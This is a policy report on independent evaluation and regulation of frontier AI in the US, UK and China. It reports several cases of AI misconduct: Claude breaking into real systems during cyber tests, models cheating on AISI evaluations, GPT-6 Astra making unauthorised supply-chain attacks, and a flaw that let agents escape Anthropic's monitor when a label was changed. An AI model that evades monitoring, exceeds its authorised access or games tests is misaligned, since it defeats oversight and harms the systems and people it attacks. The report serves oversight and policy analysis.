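Outside reviewers have not always accepted developers' conclusions. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 carrying out sabotage was very low but not negligible, though it had reservations. In May, it reviewed the section on AI automating research and development in a separate document, Anthropic's general risk report from February. METR (2026) said the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that this risk was very low.

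Anthropic's next report, in August, covered its Mythos 5 model and an unreleased one it called Model 2. In it, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", as ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026) reported. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop most of the harm if it appeared.

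*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of that argument on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without access to the company's systems, and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. METR changed no conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

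The outside reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave much less weight to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

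The reviewers' agreement with Anthropic is less reassuring than it looks. Of the several arguments in Anthropic's case, they relied most on the one that will fail first as models become more capable. The detail about monitoring also shows what private access adds, since the public report alone would have left readers with too favourable a picture.

METR had much better access for its second review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic supplied the private report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. Unlike Anthropic, it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and it said the August report had understated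 the acceleration.

A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster too. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Outsiders therefore know that the estimate rests largely on evidence they cannot see, and have to decide how far to trust METR.

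On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so the company and its reviewer still disagreed about July. Anthropic writes the threshold, decides when a model has crossed it, and had revised it in the August report. Without METR, nobody outside the company could have used Anthropic's data to contest the decision.

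Preparing for an outside review can also reveal problems. After the test escapes of the summer, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its cyber tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, staff noticed that the search had missed a batch, which contained a fourth case, from January (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

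### Evaluators inside the company

Most outside evaluators test a model through an API before release, which reveals little about how the developer uses the model internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative in which evaluators work in the developer's offices, with roughly the same access as the staff who do the company's own risk assessments. They can test live systems, question the people who run them, read internal records, and compare what they learn from each.

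METR tried this first at Anthropic in March, when one evaluator spent three weeks attacking the software that monitors the company's internal agents. The monitor covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and changing a single setting altered the label, so an agent could work unmonitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Testing through an API would probably not have found it, and reviewers reading the documents might well have recorded that the monitor existed and worked.

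In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face break-in on site at OpenAI. They had planned for two days but needed six. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to use often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be present continuously, because a developer's models, permissions and monitors change too fast for an annual visit. They also want a detailed public report at least every quarter and extra investigations after serious incidents. Reviews at the developer's discretion are easy to arrange, but a company may invite reviewers when it expects a good result. Unannounced checks would show normal conditions better, but vetting and supervising visitors at short notice is costly.

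Anthropic's new arrangement with METR follows much of this design. Six METR staff get company hardware, desks and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and pointed to the teams of resident examiners at large banks (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). The number alone is not decisive, since America's nuclear regulator may station as few as two resident inspectors at a power plant. But those inspectors apply settled rules to a mature technology and can call on a regulator's powers.

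### Who pays, who can stop a review and who may publish

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, while the nonprofits it is talking to about pilots would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet. Anthropic has acknowledged that nobody has yet settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding.

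Brundage and colleagues point out that other industries have had recurring trouble with companies choosing their own auditors. They want lead auditors to hold no shares in the companies they audit, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and those companies. They also want the field to make progress by the end of 2026 towards auditors not being paid directly by the companies they audit, which they would require at level 3 and above.

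Small evaluators find it especially hard to stay financially independent of the companies they audit. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. At 10%, a single $1 million audit would be too much for any firm with less than $10 million in annual revenue. Large consultancies can easily stay below that threshold, but they are the most likely to have other business with an AI company. An evaluator funded by donations avoids both problems, but donations may not be enough to fund a permanent team at every leading developer.

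The right to stop a review matters as much as the funding. Some contracts could include an exit clause that lets the developer block publication of the findings. The public would then learn only that a review took place, when and why. Charnock and colleagues accept that such a clause might persuade more companies to take part, but they recommend a guarantee that developers cannot block publication, because a developer would use the clause when the findings were bad. The accord does not prevent a company from dismissing its auditor or require it to explain a dismissal.

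Publication terms have varied between reviews. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the Hugging Face investigation except an agreed description of its scope and terms. METR did not need the companies' approval to publish its pilot study of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis.

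Amodei has said that a developer should be able to remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to third parties, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The commercial exception is broad. The best evidence of how fast a company's research is speeding up is also some of the company's most valuable information. November's redactions removed most of that evidence, which could happen without anyone trying to hide a bad result.

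Evaluators also need somewhere to take concerns that a company ignores. METR's public account of its March pilot describes no formal route for this, though Anthropic did act quickly on some serious findings. Charnock and colleagues propose taking unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body and, if that fails, to a government agency. The accord's board committee could hear such concerns, but the accord has no provision for taking them to a government agency.

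### Voluntary audits and a legal duty

The main argument for accepting what the companies offer is that it is available now. Illinois's compulsory audits cannot begin before 2028, and Congress has passed nothing. Voluntary reviewers have already found a hole in a monitoring system, prompted the discovery of an unreported break-in and challenged a company's account of its own progress. Few organisations can do this work, so a sudden legal mandate might bring in firms that make only superficial checks. A year or two of voluntary reviews would train people, produce standard contracts and show lawmakers what access an auditor needs.

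However, these reviews happened because Anthropic and OpenAI allowed them, and a developer with something to hide has the least reason to do so. Charnock and colleagues add that voluntary scrutiny can expose willing companies to legal and reputational risks while shielding those that refuse. A legal duty to allow reviews would remove that disadvantage. It could also give auditors a right to see documents a company would rather withhold, and hold someone accountable for ignoring the findings.

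Companies can also rewrite their own promises. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, pointed to Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. In the same reply, he recalled arguing in June that the government should have the power to block model releases, so even the company that has given outside reviewers the most access does not consider voluntary measures sufficient.

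A badly written law could achieve less than METR's current arrangement. Auditors in Illinois will have no express right to test a model, and the maximum penalty there for a first violation is about what Brundage and colleagues expect a level 2 audit to cost. The stronger argument for legislation is that it could make terms like METR's compulsory, whether or not a company signed the accord.

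## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is publicly funded and has a permanent staff that tests frontier models for the government and publishes much of what it finds. It does the same kind of testing as METR, a nonprofit, and like METR it relies on developers' consent, because no British law entitles it to access their models. In 2026 its staff produced some of the best public evidence on what the newest models can do. That same year, the US government interrupted this work with only a request to two companies.

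### Origins, money and staff

Rishi Sunak's government set up the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The institute does not license models or punish developers. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, near many of the companies whose models it tests. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, that it had over a hundred technical experts.

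In February 2025 the Labour government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name, four months before the United States renamed its own institute. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* described the change as a move away from wider social harms such as misinformation. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. Its later publications mostly support his claim. Cyber tests feature prominently, but AISI has also studied how AI persuades people, how often models flatter their users, and whether they admit to being AI when asked.

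AISI's budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The November 2026 Budget added £500 million for purposes including testing frontier AI, strengthening cyber defences with AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) does not give AISI's share of that money.

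### Access by agreement

AISI gets access to most closed models through voluntary agreements with their developers, usually before public release. It began testing models before release in the winter of 2023–24. In late 2024, AISI and the American institute jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI extended its research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft on 5 May 2026, the same day Microsoft's agreement with CAISI became public.

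Developers benefit from giving the institute access to their models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes government testers attacking its safeguards against biological misuse and finding security flaws in its products, which the company then fixed. OpenAI is not a neutral source, but its account explains why a developer would open its models to officials who cannot compel it to.

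Some of this access goes well beyond what the public gets. Developers have disabled cyber safeguards on models they gave AISI, as they often do for CAISI. One AISI team also attacks the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their AI agents, in work similar to METR's at Anthropic in March.

Like CAISI, AISI can test open-weight models without an agreement. In 2026 its staff found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In July AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, which trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks.

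### What it tests and what it publishes

The institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025. It tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, whether their safeguards withstand attack, and whether they act against their users' or developers' intentions. For many cyber tests it uses a "range", a simulated computer network. Testers give an AI agent a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and the agent works towards it alone over many steps.

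AISI regularly publishes findings about closed commercial American models, while CAISI has published little about its own tests of such models. On 28 September, for example, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It also disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations.

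AISI has also published work on how far such tests can be trusted. Evaluators usually cap how much computation an agent may use on a task. AISI found that raising the cap changed both a model's measured ability and how fast the frontier seemed to be moving, so a test with a low cap can make a dangerous model look safe. In July its staff reported finding cheating in all of their cyber capability evaluations. A model cheats when it strays outside the task or breaks the testers' rules (Mondaq, 2026). Cheating can inflate a score, because the model may have reached the goal without the skill being tested. A model that ignores its instructions during a test is also worrying in itself.

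### The test of OpenAI's Astra models

On 1 December AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range it had built. Its staff had spent five months on the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

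Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, helped to review its security design. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier AISI range, which represented a small, weakly defended company. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy has stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to take administrative control of the network's most sensitive part without human help or internet access.

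Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An unrelated fault cut a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra about 43 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, which is about 60% cheaper.

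Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists them:

- The testers had switched off the models' safeguards.
- Automated protection was running, but no security team was watching or responding.
- One of the standard Windows protections was off, and the software lacked recent security updates.
- A setup error let the models reach internal systems that they should first have had to fight their way to.

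The setup error weakens any claim that the models could break into a company like this from outside, since it removed much of that step. It matters less for the comparison between models, because GPT-5.6 Sol did not get through either. AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the agent could improve the results. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up but did not consider it proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

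Versions of the models with safeguards were already publicly available when the report came out. AISI had no power to make OpenAI do anything in response. The NCSC advised organisations that could be attacked to take outdated systems offline and to treat any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

### Losing access to American models

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. American testers had seen the model before its launch, but AISI had not. Anthropic had never left the institute out of its pre-release testing before, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed this in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.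 He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in June.

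A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to review the models and help secure US systems before partner countries got access, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

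The two governments have confirmed much less on the record. De Zoete's letter establishes that AISI missed one model, Mythos 5.1, and repeats what Anthropic said about it. The evidence for the White House request is fairly strong because it comes from officials in both governments, though they are unnamed. Nobody has shown that the request is why AISI missed Mythos 5.1. Mint presents Anthropic as having followed the request, while Bloomberg reported that the company gave AISI no explanation.

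On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, another Bloomberg report, treated this as a reversal by Washington. But according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan spoke of working with the US government and the companies to "retain" access. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* pointed out that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

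Gemini 4 Argon is weak evidence that the restriction had ended, since Google was not one of the two companies in the Politico report. The Zero Energy results are better evidence. By December AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model than those of 22 September, with its safeguards off. That test included no Anthropic model, though AISI expects to test other companies' frontier models in future.

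If the restriction began with Mythos 5.1 and ended with Narayan's announcement, it lasted about six weeks. When reporters asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation. Nothing he announced would prevent Washington from making the same request again.

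### The law that Labour promised

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. That July, in the King's Speech setting out its planned legislation, the new government said it would seek to put requirements on those developers. It never introduced a bill, and the King's Speech of May 2026 did not include one.

In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both houses, described the law on AI as patchy and confused, with no single body coordinating regulation. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called for legislation. The committee was more concerned with discrimination, privacy and the lack of redress for people harmed by AI than with the catastrophic risks that AISI studies. It also objected that large developers can pass liability on to the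 businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to prevent harm.

The November report of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), deals directly with frontier models. It identifies ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any statutory power to get access to models. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. But the evidence showed that companies set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

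The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and testing, and delay or ban a model's release. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence and the regulator would enforce the rules. Keeping the bodies separate would probably protect AISI's relationship with developers, because they might share less with testers who could also penalise them.

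Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, made a much more drastic proposal. He introduced a private member's bill, which a backbencher proposes without the government, to ban the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, which defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can override or neutralise human authorities. The bill would also monitor and restrict the "precursors" of superintelligence, the resources and inputs needed to build it, because it would be unsafe to wait for such a system to appear before applying the ban. A British ban would not reach the American laboratories where most frontier models are built, but it could affect Google DeepMind's work in London.

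The government has chosen to work through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as health, energy and water, along with data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. They would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would face tougher fines. Some members of the House of Lords proposed adding a "kill switch", a last-resort power for ministers to order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system that threatened essential services. The government refused, saying the UK cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people elsewhere from building or misusing the systems.

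| Proposal | What it would mean for developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's promised AI law | Binding requirements for makers of the most powerful models | No bill; missing from the King's Speech of May 2026 |
| Human rights committee's call for a law | More responsibility for harms that their systems cause | Recommendation; the government's reply fell due in mid-November |
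| Business committee's AI Safety and Security Bill | A regulator able to demand checks and stop a release | Recommendation for the next session of Parliament |
| Sobel's superintelligence bill | A ban on superintelligence and limits on its precursors | Second reading, the first main debate, due on 13 November; not law |
| "Kill switch" amendments from the Lords | Possible shutdown orders in an emergency | Government opposes them |
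| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | No specific duties for model developers | Before Parliament; the government says it will pass |

In October, Infosecurity Magazine reported that the government would amend the cyber bill to deal with AI-powered threats and loss of control, but the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) promised only to "explore" strengthening the bill and to look at how organisations could identify and report near misses. On 30 November Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, announced one specific amendment, which would commit the government to reviewing whether the bill's rules should also cover government services. It would not add to developers' obligations.

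### Reasons for waiting

Narayan gave the fullest version of the government's case in a speech in October. He said that Parliament's laws to protect children in the mills of the Industrial Revolution achieved little until 1833, when it created an inspectorate of four people. He argued that a law needs an institution with the expertise to apply it, and presented AISI as one.

The comparison also weakens his argument, because Parliament gave the factory inspectors legal powers, including the right to enter a mill. AISI has many more experts than the first inspectorate had inspectors, but it has no equivalent right. The UK has built the expertise that Narayan says must accompany a law, so a lack of expertise is now a weaker reason to delay one than it was in 2023.

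Narayan also argued that the problems cross borders and that no country can isolate itself when models are openly distributed. This is a good objection to a national kill switch, since closing a British data centre would not stop copies of a model from running abroad. It is a weaker objection to a reporting duty, because a company that sells its model in the UK can tell British officials about a serious incident wherever it happened.

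Burnham wants to begin with an international agreement. The UK chairs the G20 in 2027, and he hopes its members will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI that November. He has proposed four principles: human control over AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI from people who would misuse it. AISI is to publish proposed standards for the G20 to discuss. Ministers have not ruled out a law, as Narayan had told Byrne in September that the government was still considering the full range of interventions. But they may be reluctant to impose new duties on American companies while AISI's work depends on Washington's goodwill.

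Nuala Polo, who leads UK policy work at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI's effects on society, said the October package contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She expected that even incident reporting, the most modest measure under consideration, might apply only to operators of essential services. In that case, if an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would have to report the attack, but the company that built the agent might not have to tell anyone in the UK. Burnham's announcement seven weeks later did not change that.

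AISI's own advice makes waiting harder to defend. In a letter to Burnham on 29 November, it wrote that AI abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was highly uncertain about this. It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham published the letter and told MPs that independent experts might work inside the companies. Byrne asked whether developers would accept Burnham's principles, given how much evidence Anthropic had recently redacted from an evaluator's report. Burnham replied that he had spoken directly to leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought governments needed to intervene. Byrne published the transcript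 in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

A narrow law giving AISI a right of access would have helped with only some of the models it reportedly missed in September. Anthropic did not offer Mythos 5.1 outside the United States, so a duty on companies selling in the UK would not have covered it. Such a duty could have covered Claude Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models if the companies were selling them to British customers. The companies could then have used the British statute as a reason to refuse the White House request, which had no stated legal force. If Washington had issued a binding export order, the companies would have had to obey it, and the UK could only have kept the models off its own market.

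## China's filing system for generative AI

Chinese officials can keep a frontier model off the market, whereas the UK government can only test it. A company that wants to offer its own generative AI model to the public in mainland China must first assess the model and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. By the end of October 2026 companies had filed 1,245 services, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). The filing tests mostly check whether a model produces illegal or offensive content. Chinese documents on loss of control and other severe risks are mostly guidance or drafts.

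China has no general AI law. Ministries have issued rules under three statutes, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information (解, 任 and 周, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*). The first of these rules, in 2022, covered recommendation algorithms, and by 2026 the rules also covered chatbots that imitate people. The most important rule for frontier developers is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA, 2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. It took effect that August and is binding, despite the word "interim".

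### Which services need a filing

Article 2 applies the measures to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. It has no compute or revenue threshold, so it covers a start-up with a small model as well as Alibaba. Companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt.

The CAC's draft of April 2023 would have required every provider to apply for a security assessment before launch. The final text limited this requirement to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023), meaning those that could sway opinion or get people to act together. A popular chatbot easily fits that description. Such services must also file their algorithms with the CAC.

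In practice, officials ask for more than that. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a guide to whether companies need to file, describes two routes for public services. A company that offers its own model must file the service, while one that only builds on somebody else's filed model must follow a lighter procedure and register its application with the local internet office.

If a travel agency adds a chatbot to its app and the chatbot calls a filed Alibaba model over the internet, the agency registers it. If the agency instead downloads an open-weight model that nobody has filed and runs it on its own servers, it needs a full filing, even though it didn't train the model. Writing prompts or connecting the model to the agency's own documents does not normally change which requirement applies. Retraining the model might, but regulators have not published a threshold for how much retraining requires a full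 filing.

### What a model has to pass

The tests come from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is an English translation. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so failing to follow it is not in itself an offence. But its stated purposes include supporting filing and registration, so a company that wants officials to accept its filing has a strong reason to follow it.

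The first checks are on training data. A company must sample each source, such as a website or an open dataset, before collecting from it and again afterwards. If more than 5% of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use any of that source. The company must also filter all its data before training. To check the filtering, assessors read at least 4,000 items of each type, and at least 96% must pass.

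The company then writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and updates it every month. The standard sets a minimum number of questions for each risk:

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions per risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "core socialist values" | 8 | 50 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | Ethnicity, belief, sex, region |
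| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | Privacy, reputation, physical or mental harm |
| Unfit for sensitive services | 2 | 20 | Wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the first two groups account for 850 of them. The company can distribute questions beyond the minimums as it likes.

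At least 90% of the sampled answers must contain none of the 31 risks. This threshold applies to the model's output before filtering, which may explain why it is not higher. Because it is an overall rate, a model tested on 2,000 questions, 50 of them about terrorism, could fail all 50 and score 97.5% if it passed the rest.

A separate test of refusals requires the company to have at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, assessors draw 300 questions from each set, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those from the first and at most 5% of those from the second. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot cannot pass by refusing every political question.

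Instructions for making a weapon would presumably count as "other content prohibited by laws", the last item in the first group. But the standard covers bad answers and does not require tests of dangerous abilities, such as how much a model helps a novice with a pathogen, whether it can break into a network, or whether it resists being shut down. The requirements closest to frontier security are regular audits of the development software, checks for hidden backdoors, and separation of the computers that train a model from those that run it.

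CSET's translators doubt that officials can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" among Chinese developers.

### Filing, and what follows it

A company applies to the internet office of its province or city, which forwards the application to the CAC. The application describes the model's origin and training data, what the service can do, and how the company controls content and risk. Beijing's office assigns each applicant an official for guidance and has cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). By February 2026, companies in the city had filed 216 models. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) put the city's share of the national total at about 30%.

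Some companies wait much longer. According to ITHome's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026), Apple's AI features for iPhones in China completed their filing on 8 July 2026. The filing number includes the digits 20250616. If those are the date the application entered the system, the filing took more than a year. The filing may not explain the whole delay, since Apple also had to bring in a Chinese partner, Alibaba, whose Qwen models supply part of the service.

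New filings rose from about 30 a month between January and April 2026 to more than 60 a month between May and October. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counted 748 filed services and 435 registered applications at the end of 2025. The totals reached 868 and 530 by the end of April and 1,245 and 955 by the end of October. The increase coincides with a CAC campaign, announced on 30 April, that made unfiled models a main target. The market was also growing quickly, so the campaign is probably only part of the reason. The CAC warns that the filing and registration totals are not counts of models or companies.

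A filed service must display the model's name and filing number. Under the standard, the company should repeat its own assessment after an important update. Under Article 14 of the measures, a provider that finds illegal content must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. The provider must also act against users who break the law, and report them. Article 19 requires providers to cooperate with inspections, including by explaining their training data and how their algorithms work.

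CAC rules of September 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a cybersecurity incident of the second-lowest grade or above to the provincial internet office, according to a Mondaq review of that year. The same month, the committee behind the filing standard issued a guide for generative AI services that grades incidents by their effect on users, business and society. Its examples of incidents that call for an immediate report include serious breaches of core socialist values and large data leaks. California gives developers 15 days to report a different kind of incident.

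### Penalties and the amended Cybersecurity Law

The measures set no fines of their own, and Article 21 refers officials to the penalties in other laws. Where those laws are silent, officials can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order a correction, and can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. If a foreign service breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the CAC have it blocked.

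Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, let officials fine first offenders immediately for several kinds of breach, according to Mondaq. Previously, officials could only warn them. If a failure to protect networks or manage online information has especially severe consequences, a company can be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) and the individuals responsible up to 1 million yuan. The maximum company fine is close to the top penalty for a first violation in New York or Illinois. It is small for a large developer, and losing access to the Chinese market would cost such a company far more.

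The amendments also put AI into one of the country's basic statutes for the first time. The new clause commits the state to supporting AI development and to strengthening ethics rules, risk monitoring and security supervision, but it gives developers no specific new duty.

### Severe risks, mostly outside binding law

Chinese officials have written about loss of control since at least September 2024, when a safety framework issued under the CAC's guidance said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added that a sudden "leap" in intelligence could come before these behaviors, and introduced the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", according to Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report. An expert commentary on the CAC's website described the principle as a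 guard against threats to human survival. The frameworks are guidance that developers are not legally required to follow.

In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents. It lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk and tells developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. It also states that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The document is titled "Implementation Opinions", the usual form for policy guidance in China, and published accounts mention no penalty for breach, although Outlook India calls its provisions "rules".

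China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, an AI safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world. Work on a general AI law is at an earlier stage. In August a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader legislation.

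| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Binding? | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | In force | Yes | Hardly any |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | In force | Recommended, but used for filing | Hardly any |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law | In force | Yes, but states only principles | Risk monitoring in general terms |
| Safety governance frameworks, 2024 and 2025 | Published | No | Loss of control |
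| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Issued | No known penalty | Loss of control of agents |
| National standard for agent safety | Being drafted | Yes, once adopted | Agents |
| General AI law | Under research | Not yet | Unknown |

### Takedowns, closures and inspections

Officials have enforced the filing duty since at least July 2024. That month Chongqing's internet office summoned the operators of two websites that had offered generative AI without a security assessment or a filing, and ordered them to stop.

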